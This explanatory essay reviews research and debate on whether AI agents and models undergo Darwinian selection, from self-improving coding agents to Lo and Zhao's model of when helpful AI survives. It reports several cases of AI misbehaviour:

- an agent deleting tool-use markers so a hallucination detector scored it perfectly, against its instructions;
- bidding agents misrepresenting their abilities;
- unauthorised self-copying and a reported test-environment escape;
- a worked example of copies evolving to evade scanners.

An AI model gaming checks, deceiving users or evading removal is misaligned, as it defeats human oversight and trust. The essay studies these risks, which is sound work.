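4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Keeping the weaker agents helped, since the best agent descended from two versions that had scored below their parents. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during the search. With that model, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent.

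Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for selecting parents, and the agents could change neither. Boudry therefore classifies the system as breeding in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but the biologists he is responding to think it is moving towards evolution without a breeder.

One of the system's runs, however, shows how a breeder's criterion can fail. The language model sometimes made up the results of tools it had never used, and the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. Their detector relied on markers that the code recorded whenever the model used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model still made up results, but the detector could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the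 agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They caught this case by examining the agent's changes. Another agent made real progress on the problem but got a lower score, so a breeder who selected by score alone would have chosen the agent that cheated.

Later systems automate more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes *Hyperagents*, which lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which guides its search by the productivity of whole clades, each consisting of an agent and its descendants. Agents that can change how they produce new versions cannot necessarily choose the test those versions must pass.

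### Cooperation and selfishness among language-model agents

Other researchers have put populations of language-model agents under selection to see whether cooperation survives. In an early experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

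Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. The two Claude runs in which cooperation didn't grow started with slightly lower donations, averaging 44 and 47 per cent, against 50 to 54 per cent in the others. But selection may not have been the main cause of the growth. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have tended to write generous strategies anyway. The agents also knew that the best performers would survive, and could plan for it.

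Results with newer models are mixed. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Pairs played 1,000 rounds, which gave them ample time to retaliate. In simulated populations of 12, higher-earning types spread until one had taken over. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral type narrowly led in the other two.

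When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves flipped at random, aggression took over in up to 77 per cent of runs. Even without selection, a type that starts with two thirds of the population would take over in 67 per cent of runs. Only three of the twelve combinations exceeded 67 per cent, so in most of them selection did not help aggression.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found much worse results in larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom picked a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. In one of the three games, each player could keep one unit or put it into a pot that was doubled and shared equally. In a group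 of $n$, a contributor gets back $2/n$ of their own unit, which is half a unit among 4 players but about 0.03 among 64.

| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% |

In the shared-pot game with groups of 64, total earnings fell almost to the lowest possible level. Players could see only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular free-rider, as they could have in a two-person game. That probably explains much of the difference from Zúñiga Bolívar's result, although the two experiments also used different selection rules.

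The selfishness in this experiment came from the users' instructions, so the experiment shows how a selfish trait can spread but not how one originates. It still supports Hendrycks's point about breeders. Each simulated user freely chose what to run, and together they bred a population that left nearly everyone worse off.

It is less clear whether deception gives agents an advantage. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, all built on Kimi-K2, competed under simulated selection. In one of the games, the payoff-maximisers outcompeted the deceivers and came to dominate. But in an experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents that rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so.

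### Selection without any planning

Unlike most of these games, the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no information about what they were playing for. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. No agent had any memory or feedback, and neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts was given the payment rule.

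In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even on average. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other market charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, and did not penalise errors. An agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The average fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy dropped to 10 per cent, because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right. Prompts in the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of this market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

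A third condition addressed the weakness in Vallinder and Hughes's design by removing two agents at random each round, so that there was no selection. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model's rewriting tended to make prompts more careful. In the Price equation, this effect would be the last term, the difference between parents and offspring. It probably accounts for some of the improvement in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it would have worked against selection, but selection had the stronger effect.

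This is good evidence that a population of AI agents can come to serve its customers badly when no agent is trying to and no rule rewards it. But the market paid in full for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that such agents would do less well where somebody checks the work, and worry more about tasks that nobody checks. As in Ofria's experiment, it matters how well the breeders can see what they are selecting.

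In all these experiments, the researchers themselves built the selection process that copied winners and removed losers. Companies, most of which pay for tokens, do something similar when they try several prompts, drop the ones that lose money and copy the rest. But developers also retrain models and customers complain, and neither happened in this simulated market. To show that deployed AI is under the same kind of selection, researchers would have to find out which prompts and models companies actually copy, and whether the profitable ones are also the harmful ones. Even a developer that had made each model safe would need to know this, since all the agents in the simulated market ran on the same unchanged model. Pilgrim and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, on the question of whether aligning individual models is enough.

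## The dispute over evolvable AI: bred by humans or evolving on its own

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI in the real world could soon evolve much as Ray's programs did in Tierra. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reprints their abstract, which defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Under this definition, not only a model's weights but also an agent's instructions, its learning method and the rules for where it runs could vary, pass to new versions and spread if they work.

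Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, which amounts to domestication, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection is blind and the environment is open. Most of their examples from current AI research are breeding. Developers already use variation and selection to improve prompts, for instance, and a system called AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning from basic mathematical operations, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports. But Müller and colleagues think research is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario, where they expect cheating, parasitism and deception to arise routinely.

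Boudry and Friederich had argued that today's AI is domesticated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputed the warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, and he then condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (July 2026). They defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?* Both sides think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding is in the meantime.

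### A new major transition?

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution in 1995. These are the few occasions when life began to store information in a new way, or when a new kind of individual appeared. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks gives the example of early life, which relied on fragile RNA until DNA provided a more stable store of genetic information. Other transitions joined separate organisms. The complex cells of plants and animals probably began as a union of two microbes that could each live and reproduce alone. After such a transition, the former individuals can reproduce only as parts of the larger one.

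Critics complained that the original list of eight transitions lacked unity. Biologists have since focused on the emergence of new individuals, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry didn't think any of the transitions was inevitable, or that another would necessarily follow. Their theory therefore doesn't imply that AI must be the next transition.

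Müller and colleagues see early signs of a transition in AI. Systems are becoming more complex, developers pass on improvements in new forms such as adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), and teams of agents are starting to work as units. They acknowledge that the transition is incomplete, because people still supply the power and hardware that keep AI running and developers' deployment policies limit open-ended evolution. Brooks objects that these changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

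The warning doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more intelligent than itself, and it does so without a major evolutionary transition. Müller and colleagues use the example to argue that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. They also expect an efficient self-copying system to divert resources that both AI and people need.

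### Inheriting what a parent learned

An AI agent that finds a better way to do a job can write it into the code or instructions that its successors start with, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the muscles their parent built up at work. It speeds up evolution because, as Farmer and Belin argued, a lineage doesn't have to wait for improvements to arise by chance.

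AI could also choose which variations to try. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model might identify what it needs to survive and spread, then find suitable code on the internet. Bacteria acquire resistance genes in a similar way, but without foresight. "The potential speed of AI evolution is deeply alarming," Steels said in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

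Boudry and Friederich see intelligent design as a reason to consider AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues see it as a reason to expect faster evolution. The two claims are compatible because the effect depends on who designs the improvements. When engineers choose them, design gives the engineers more control over the result. If an escaped system chose its own, design would help it adapt faster than people could respond.

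### Two ways for breeders to lose control

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. People bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps them escape human control. But developers breed AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They could therefore end up with a system that is able to disobey, even if they never select for disobedience.

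Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess engines for playing strength for decades, and the engines now far outplay every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. He concludes that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that it arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

The chess example is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence by itself creates a desire for power. But Müller and colleagues also worry about ability, and playing chess well doesn't help a program escape from a computer. The skills that make an agent useful for managing servers, writing software and negotiating with people would also help it escape. The example would be much stronger if chess engines had become better at those tasks and stayed just as easy to control.

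The other mechanism Müller and colleagues describe is imperfect containment. They expect any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI to favour whatever gets around it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a billion unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and one in a million can partly hide from the defenders' scanner. Each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of the hidden ones, and the survivors then copy themselves until there are a billion again. Hidden copies are ten times as likely to survive, so each sweep multiplies their odds by ten. They make up about half the population after six sweeps and about 99 per cent after eight.

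A better defence can create stronger selection for evasion. A scanner that removed 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies, but no more of the hidden ones than a weaker scanner did, would bring the hidden copies to half the population in three sweeps.

Müller and colleagues go too far, though, when they imply that only perfect control will work. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. In the example, only a tenth of the hidden copies survive each sweep, so each survivor has to become ten copies before the next one to keep their number steady. If each can become only five, the hidden copies' share of the population will still grow, but their number will halve with every sweep until they die out. Containment has to remove the most resistant variant faster than it can copy itself, which is much easier while there are few copies and few variants.

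Their proposed controls target this early stage. They want a human to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. They would treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, recording where each came from and reviewing it before anyone reuses it. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. They also call for licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system. Above all, they say, humans must keep central and complete control of AI reproduction.

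### Many breeders

Central control is already difficult because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to copy and modify. Users, hobbyists and competitors choose which versions to keep. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select a model for docility, but a platform may then select among modified versions of it for engagement, and criminals may select those that evade filters.

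Boudry answers that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people created medieval crops and most dog breeds without a central programme, each making their own choices and often not thinking about breeding. Because they wanted different things, dogs developed in many directions, and he thinks similarly varied demands make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. He accepts that bad actors may breed harmful systems, but compares these to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made addictive for profit, and attributes the harm to human intentions.

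He is right that selection by many breeders is not blind selection. But variety among breeders protects people only if the breeders select for different traits. A spammer, a fraudster and a propagandist have different aims, but all of them want a model that gets past filters. The experiment by Willis and colleagues also showed how users choosing freely could breed a population that left almost everyone worse off. Such harm can be serious even if no AI ever evolves on its own.

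Some cases fall between the two scenarios. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry says house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised. Models with public weights are somewhat similar, because a person still decides to make each copy but nobody can stop all copying.

### Whether deception helps a system spread

Müller and colleagues cite deception by current models as a sign that breeders can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks they misread this evidence. Language models learn from text by people, who often lie, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would say. For evolution to explain the deception, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations because of an inherited tendency to deceive. Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception,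 since laboratories that discover it retrain the model.

But retraining removes only the deception that developers notice, and Ofria's organisms evolved to pass a test while keeping the trait the test was meant to remove. In their reply, Müller and colleagues also argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives a system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including copying itself with variations. Boudry expects evolution to come before genuine deception, but on this account deception could come first and allow evolution to start.

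Boudry responds that these models show only the appearance of deception, because their own survival doesn't depend on the outcome. That doesn't answer the point about leverage, because an engineer who grants access after a false message has granted it regardless of what produced the message. Boudry himself accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. The authors' argument is weak where they say deception can lead to replication, because their short reply gives no example of a model that gained copies by deceiving anyone.

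Boudry thinks much of the confusion comes from the word "goal". An animal's goals are drives that it carries into every situation, tied to a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas a program's goal is a narrow target that somebody set. A language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He quotes forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who defend talk of AI motivations because it helps predict what the systems do.

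Even if Boudry is right about goals, a lineage could begin without any drives, as the parasites in Tierra did. A person could start one by telling an agent to keep itself running. Selection would then favour the versions that did this best, including any that ignored a later instruction to stop.

Müller and colleagues add that breeders will increasingly judge AI by its "phenotype", meaning how it behaves, because they can't follow what happens inside it. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry again answers that dog breeders managed without knowing any genetics. But when a dog turns vicious, its owner can usually deal with it before it breeds. A hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, so one unusual situation could trigger it in thousands of places at once.

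### Malware and other precedents

Boudry also argues that feral AI wouldn't end the world. The closest precedent he finds is malicious software, which he calls "a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software" in a comment on his site. Viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always caught up before any infected every computer. He expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which "docile, well-aligned AIs" help to hunt it down.

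Defenders have coped with a stream of new attacks for forty years, which is reassuring. Their record is weaker evidence about evolution, because human programmers write most new malware, and a virus that scrambles its code usually changes how it looks without gaining new abilities. A feral model would probably be more inventive than a virus, since an AI agent might find a new way into a computer by itself. But a large model needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity, so far fewer computers could run it, and it would be much harder to hide than a virus of a few kilobytes.

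How well Boudry's biological precedents apply to AI depends on whether it would need humans. He says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. But both need their victims. Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier microbes. The cyanobacteria gained nothing from the harm and did not need the organisms that died. An AI lineage that still relied on people to run its data centres would be more like a parasite, but one that could maintain its own hardware would have less reason to leave anything for humans.

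Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans drove several large animals to extinction, which is an awkward precedent for his view. He answers that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This defence works only if domesticated AI stays loyal and capable enough to win. Müller and colleagues doubt that breeders can ensure this.

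### Merging with AI

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think humans and AI could merge into a single organism, as some once-separate organisms have. People would provide energy and reproduction, and AI would be the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

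Influence and reliance aren't enough to make a new individual, though. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes that human–AI evolution could take:

- **AI that lasts without reproducing.** Developers keep retraining a system, as they do today, and it changes the conditions in which humans evolve. No human–AI combination reproduces, so there is no new individual.
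- **AI lineages that reproduce.** They form partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did.
- **AI that children inherit.** It becomes a normal part of human development, and selection can act on person and AI together.

A true merger would solve a problem that Butler left open, because if neither humans nor AI could leave descendants without the other, a lineage that harmed its partner would harm itself. Humans and AI don't depend on each other in this way now. A model spreads when customers pay for it, whether or not they have children, so its spread is only loosely connected to how many descendants they have.

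AI's human origin does not protect people from it either. Rainey discusses cancers that pass from one Tasmanian devil to another. They began as an animal's own cells and became separate lineages that live as parasites on the species.

Hochberg says a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the whole became more complex and stable. But a more stable whole can be worse for its parts. If people lived on inside a human–AI individual without deciding anything important, they would have been replaced in the sense of losing control, however well the whole functioned.

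### How much precaution

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They find it alarming that they and Hendrycks have arrived at similar intuitions. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, since they had read Hendrycks's paper and built on it.

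Boudry objects that people who apply the principle consider the risks of a technology but overlook the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception.

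In practice, Boudry's policy views are not very different from those of Müller and colleagues, because he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would burden few people, as few have a legitimate need to let software spread without permission. His objection is stronger against licences and reviews for ordinary models, which could delay useful products. Even the Rio wording specifies "cost-effective" measures, so Müller and colleagues would need to show that licences and reviews meet that condition.

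They also argued about a comparison with COVID. The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues said he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. But if nobody can predict how feral AI will arise, that strengthens the case for restricting self-copying, which every route would require.

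### The observation that would decide it

Regulators can't use the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem scenario until somebody can measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would ask whether an AI system

- can create copies or new instances by itself;
- keeps changes to its prompts, memory, code or weights;
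- has ways to vary, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- faces selection, whether from benchmarks, customers or attempts to remove it;
- can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

They write that the central question is "Can this system become a lineage?" They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each lineage and to be able to revoke any variant. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

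Many commercial agents already have several of these properties, and customers select among all of them, so a high score wouldn't by itself distinguish a feral system from a domesticated one. Independent copying comes closest to distinguishing them, and the proposed limits on cloud computing and self-deployment are also meant to prevent it. Rana and Singh don't say how many generations or how much variation would be too much.

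Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorisation, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". A reader commenting on Boudry's rejoinder describes OpenAI agents that broke out of an isolated test environment. Such an escape does not show whether a system's descendants will become better at staying out. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* likewise states that, to succeed humans, machines would have to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it.

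Researchers could settle the dispute by finding a population of AI systems that copies itself without human permission for many generations, in which variants that evade removal or deceive people become more common because they leave more copies. They could test for this by letting agents copy themselves inside a sealed network with realistic defences, saving some of the earliest ones, and later testing them and their descendants against the same defences. If the descendants survived better and no person had selected or improved them, Müller and colleagues would have strong evidence that current AI can sustain the ecosystem scenario. If the lineages kept dying out, or lasted only while people maintained them, Boudry would have good grounds for saying that AI is still domesticated.

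## Lo and Zhao's model of when helpful AI survives selection

Tyler Cowen complained on Marginal Revolution in 2023 that Hendrycks had no model, and named two things a model should contain. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so for a while AI should evolve to please. The second is that people can offer AI something like an employment contract, and stop investing in systems that shirk. Cowen wanted to know how Hendrycks could confidently put the chance of doom above 80 per cent without working through either point.

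Lo and Zhao, two finance researchers at MIT, published a model in November 2026 that includes a version of both. In the model, helping humans puts an AI lineage at some disadvantage, people reward the helpers to the extent that they can identify them, and selection determines how much helping survives. Helping sometimes disappears and sometimes survives in full, depending on a few quantities nobody has yet measured.

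### The set-up

The individual in the model is an *AI instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A lineage consists of instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting roughly three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances it adds to the next cycle.

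In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances (the self-directed action) or spends part of its earnings on a service to humans, such as public health work (the aligned action). "Alignment" here refers only to this behaviour, so a system that helped people for bad reasons would still count as aligned. A lineage passes on its *aligned share*, $f$, the probability that any one of its instances helps.

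Most generations are normal. Occasionally a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once, because they share weights, hardware and power supplies. After a shock, an instance leaves offspring only if humans restore it or the lineage can restore itself. The model uses these quantities:

- $p$ is the probability of a shock in any generation.
- $c$ is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings.
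- $s$ is people's accuracy. They support a helpful instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means never making a mistake.
- $r = 2s - 1$ is the difference between those two probabilities.
- $B$ is the reward that a supported instance gets in a normal generation, as a fraction of normal earnings.
- $h_H$ and $h_A$ are the offspring an instance gets after a shock through human restoration and through the lineage's own.

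If $m$ is the number of offspring that normal earnings pay for, the averages are:

| Action | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 - c + sB)$ |
| Self-directed | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 + (1-s)B)$ |

A helpful instance therefore gains $r h_H$ offspring in a shock. In a normal generation it gains $m(rB - c)$, which is negative unless the rewards cover the cost.

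### Why a lineage can gain by hedging

Selection does not always favour the action that produces more offspring on average. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example. One action works in 80 per cent of generations and another in the remaining 20 per cent. In any generation, the same action works for every copy in a lineage, and copies that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. A copy that always takes the first action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the second action works. A lineage that splits its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions survives. Its copies succeed only 68 per cent of the time, but no lineage with a different split grows faster in the long run.

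If each successful copy leaves two offspring, this lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in most generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the others. Over many generations, its growth averages about 21 per cent per generation. With a 90 to 10 split, it would average about 16 per cent.

Because growth compounds, long-run success depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor, which gives great weight to disasters. For a lineage with aligned share $f$ it is

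$$I(f) = p\log\left[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\right] + (1-p)\log\left[m\left(1+(1-s)B + f(rB-c)\right)\right]$$

The lineage with the highest $I(f)$ eventually outnumbers the rest. Helping people can work like insurance, with a small regular loss that improves the lineage's chance of repair after a shock. Cowen had wondered whether AI systems would be risk-neutral. In this model the answer hardly matters, because selection favours lineages that cautiously spread their risks, whatever attitude to risk an instance has.

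### How much helping selection favours

Theorem 1 of Lo and Zhao gives the share of helping that selection favours:

1. If people choose at random ($s = 0.5$), the share is zero. Helpful AI may make humanity richer and better at repairing machines, but every lineage benefits from that and only the helpers have paid for it.
2. If people do better than chance and $rB \ge c$, the share is 100 per cent.
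3. If people do better than chance but $rB < c$, selection favours helping only as insurance, and the share can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

The condition $rB \ge c$ closely resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. This avoids Hendrycks's objection that AI and humans are unrelated, as long as the rewards for helping go to helpers often enough.

If people provide only restoration ($B = 0$), the favoured share is

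$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts for human repairs that go to instances that didn't help, and the third for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

Suppose a shock comes once in 50 generations ($p = 0.02$) and helping costs a tenth of earnings ($c = 0.1$).

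| People's accuracy, $s$ | Self-repair relative to human repair, $h_A/h_H$ | Favoured share of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | about 0.063 or more | 0 |

With $s = 0.9$, $r$ is 0.8 and the second term is $0.98 \times 0.1/0.8 = 0.1225$, so a 10 per cent error rate removes more than half of the helping. At that error rate, helping disappears once a lineage can do for itself about a sixteenth of what humans do for it. Even a lineage with no self-repair has an incentive to help only if people are right more than 85.5 per cent of the time.

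Restoration alone cannot support a share above $p/c$. Making AI infrastructure more reliable lowers $p$ and so weakens the incentive to help. If shocks came once in 200 generations, selection could favour a share of at most 5 per cent in this example.

### Paying for help in normal times

Rewards in normal generations make a much larger difference. They change the first term of the formula to $p[1+(1-s)B]/(c-rB)$, which rises steeply as $rB$ approaches $c$. In the example with 90 per cent accuracy and no self-repair, a reward of 5 per cent of earnings raises the favoured share from 7.8 to 21 per cent. A reward of 10 per cent raises it to 89 per cent, and a slightly larger reward raises it to 100 per cent.

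In these terms, critics of Hendrycks who compare AI to domestic animals believe that $rB$ exceeds $c$. They are probably right about many products. A translation program earns money by translating well, so helping its customers brings in more than it costs.

Their case is weaker where buyers can't reliably tell help from harm. If buyers are right only 55 per cent of the time, $r$ is 0.1, and the reward must be as large as an instance's entire normal earnings to cover a cost of 10 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy, no reward is large enough. Customers may also reward flattery more often than honest advice. That would put $s$ below 0.5, a case the model does not cover. A customer's payment also doesn't reward a system for benefiting people who never bought it.

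### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend its earnings on its own backup systems instead of on helping people. Helping yields $r h_H/c$ units of restoration for each unit of earnings given up, or 8 in the example if $h_H$ is 1 and accuracy is 90 per cent. Once self-repair yields more than that, selection switches from helping to self-reliance, and the favoured share drops immediately to zero.

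Helping can also disappear without any new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of restoration, a growing AI population leaves less for each instance, so the ratio $h_A/h_H$ rises. In the table's third row, where the ratio is 0.05, about 27 per cent more instances would raise it past 0.063 and end the incentive to help. Later shocks might reduce the population and bring the incentive back, but only temporarily if AI can keep growing without human repairs.

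The other danger is that too few people check which AI systems deserve support. Checking takes effort, and people who never check may benefit just as much from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao model two inherited human types, one that checks and one that chooses at random. If both types get the same benefit, the checkers have fewer descendants and die out, and helpful AI loses its advantage. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can persist, but only once enough people do it. In the example, even if checkers never made mistakes and AI could not repair itself, more than 71 per cent of people would have to check before selection favoured any helping.

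Treating checking as an inherited trait is odd. The model has 25 to 120 AI generations for every human one, but people change their habits much faster than once a generation, by copying each other or paying a regulator. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic process in which users and developers copy whichever strategies earn more. Developers either pay for safety or don't. Users can adopt AI blindly, avoid it, or check on developers and drop those that behave badly.

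Their model tends to settle into one of three outcomes: unsafe AI that people avoid, unsafe AI that people widely use, or safe AI that people widely use. The safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can check at least occasionally without too much effort. The free-rider problem remains because users who blindly trust a safe developer avoid the effort of checking. But governments can make checking easier, for example through transparency rules.

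### Enough helping for humans to survive

Selection can favour some helping and still leave too little for humans to survive. In the model, the human population has its own positive growth rate, to which aligned activity adds and from which self-directed activity subtracts. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If they can grow without limit, the aligned share that humans need is

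$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit from a unit of aligned activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, humans need half of all activity to be aligned. A share of 7.8 per cent would be enough only if aligned activity did about twelve times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. If the share falls short and AI can outgrow humans without their repairs, the human population declines to zero, even though some instances may go on helping throughout.

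Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values, with no rewards in normal times and no self-repair. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9 per cent of them and enough helping in only 2.4 per cent. The ranges of values were illustrative and the result depends heavily on them, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. With frequent shocks, accurate people, helping that took little from the helper and a low required share, 99.7 per cent of combinations passed. A reward of 20 per cent of earnings alone raised the original figure to 36.4 per cent.

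The model supports Butler's conjecture in one respect. If AI cannot repair itself, it cannot drive humans to extinction, even when selection favours too little kindness. As the human population falls, repairs become scarce, and the next few shocks cut the AI population back. If AI can repair itself, a decline in the human population can lead to further decline, because fewer humans make fewer repairs, which weakens AI's incentive to help them.

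The outcome can then depend on luck. Of 1,000 simulations that began with the same populations and differed only in when shocks occurred, 52 per cent reached the required level of helping within ten human generations. Early shocks benefited humans by slowing the growth of AI while human numbers were still rising.

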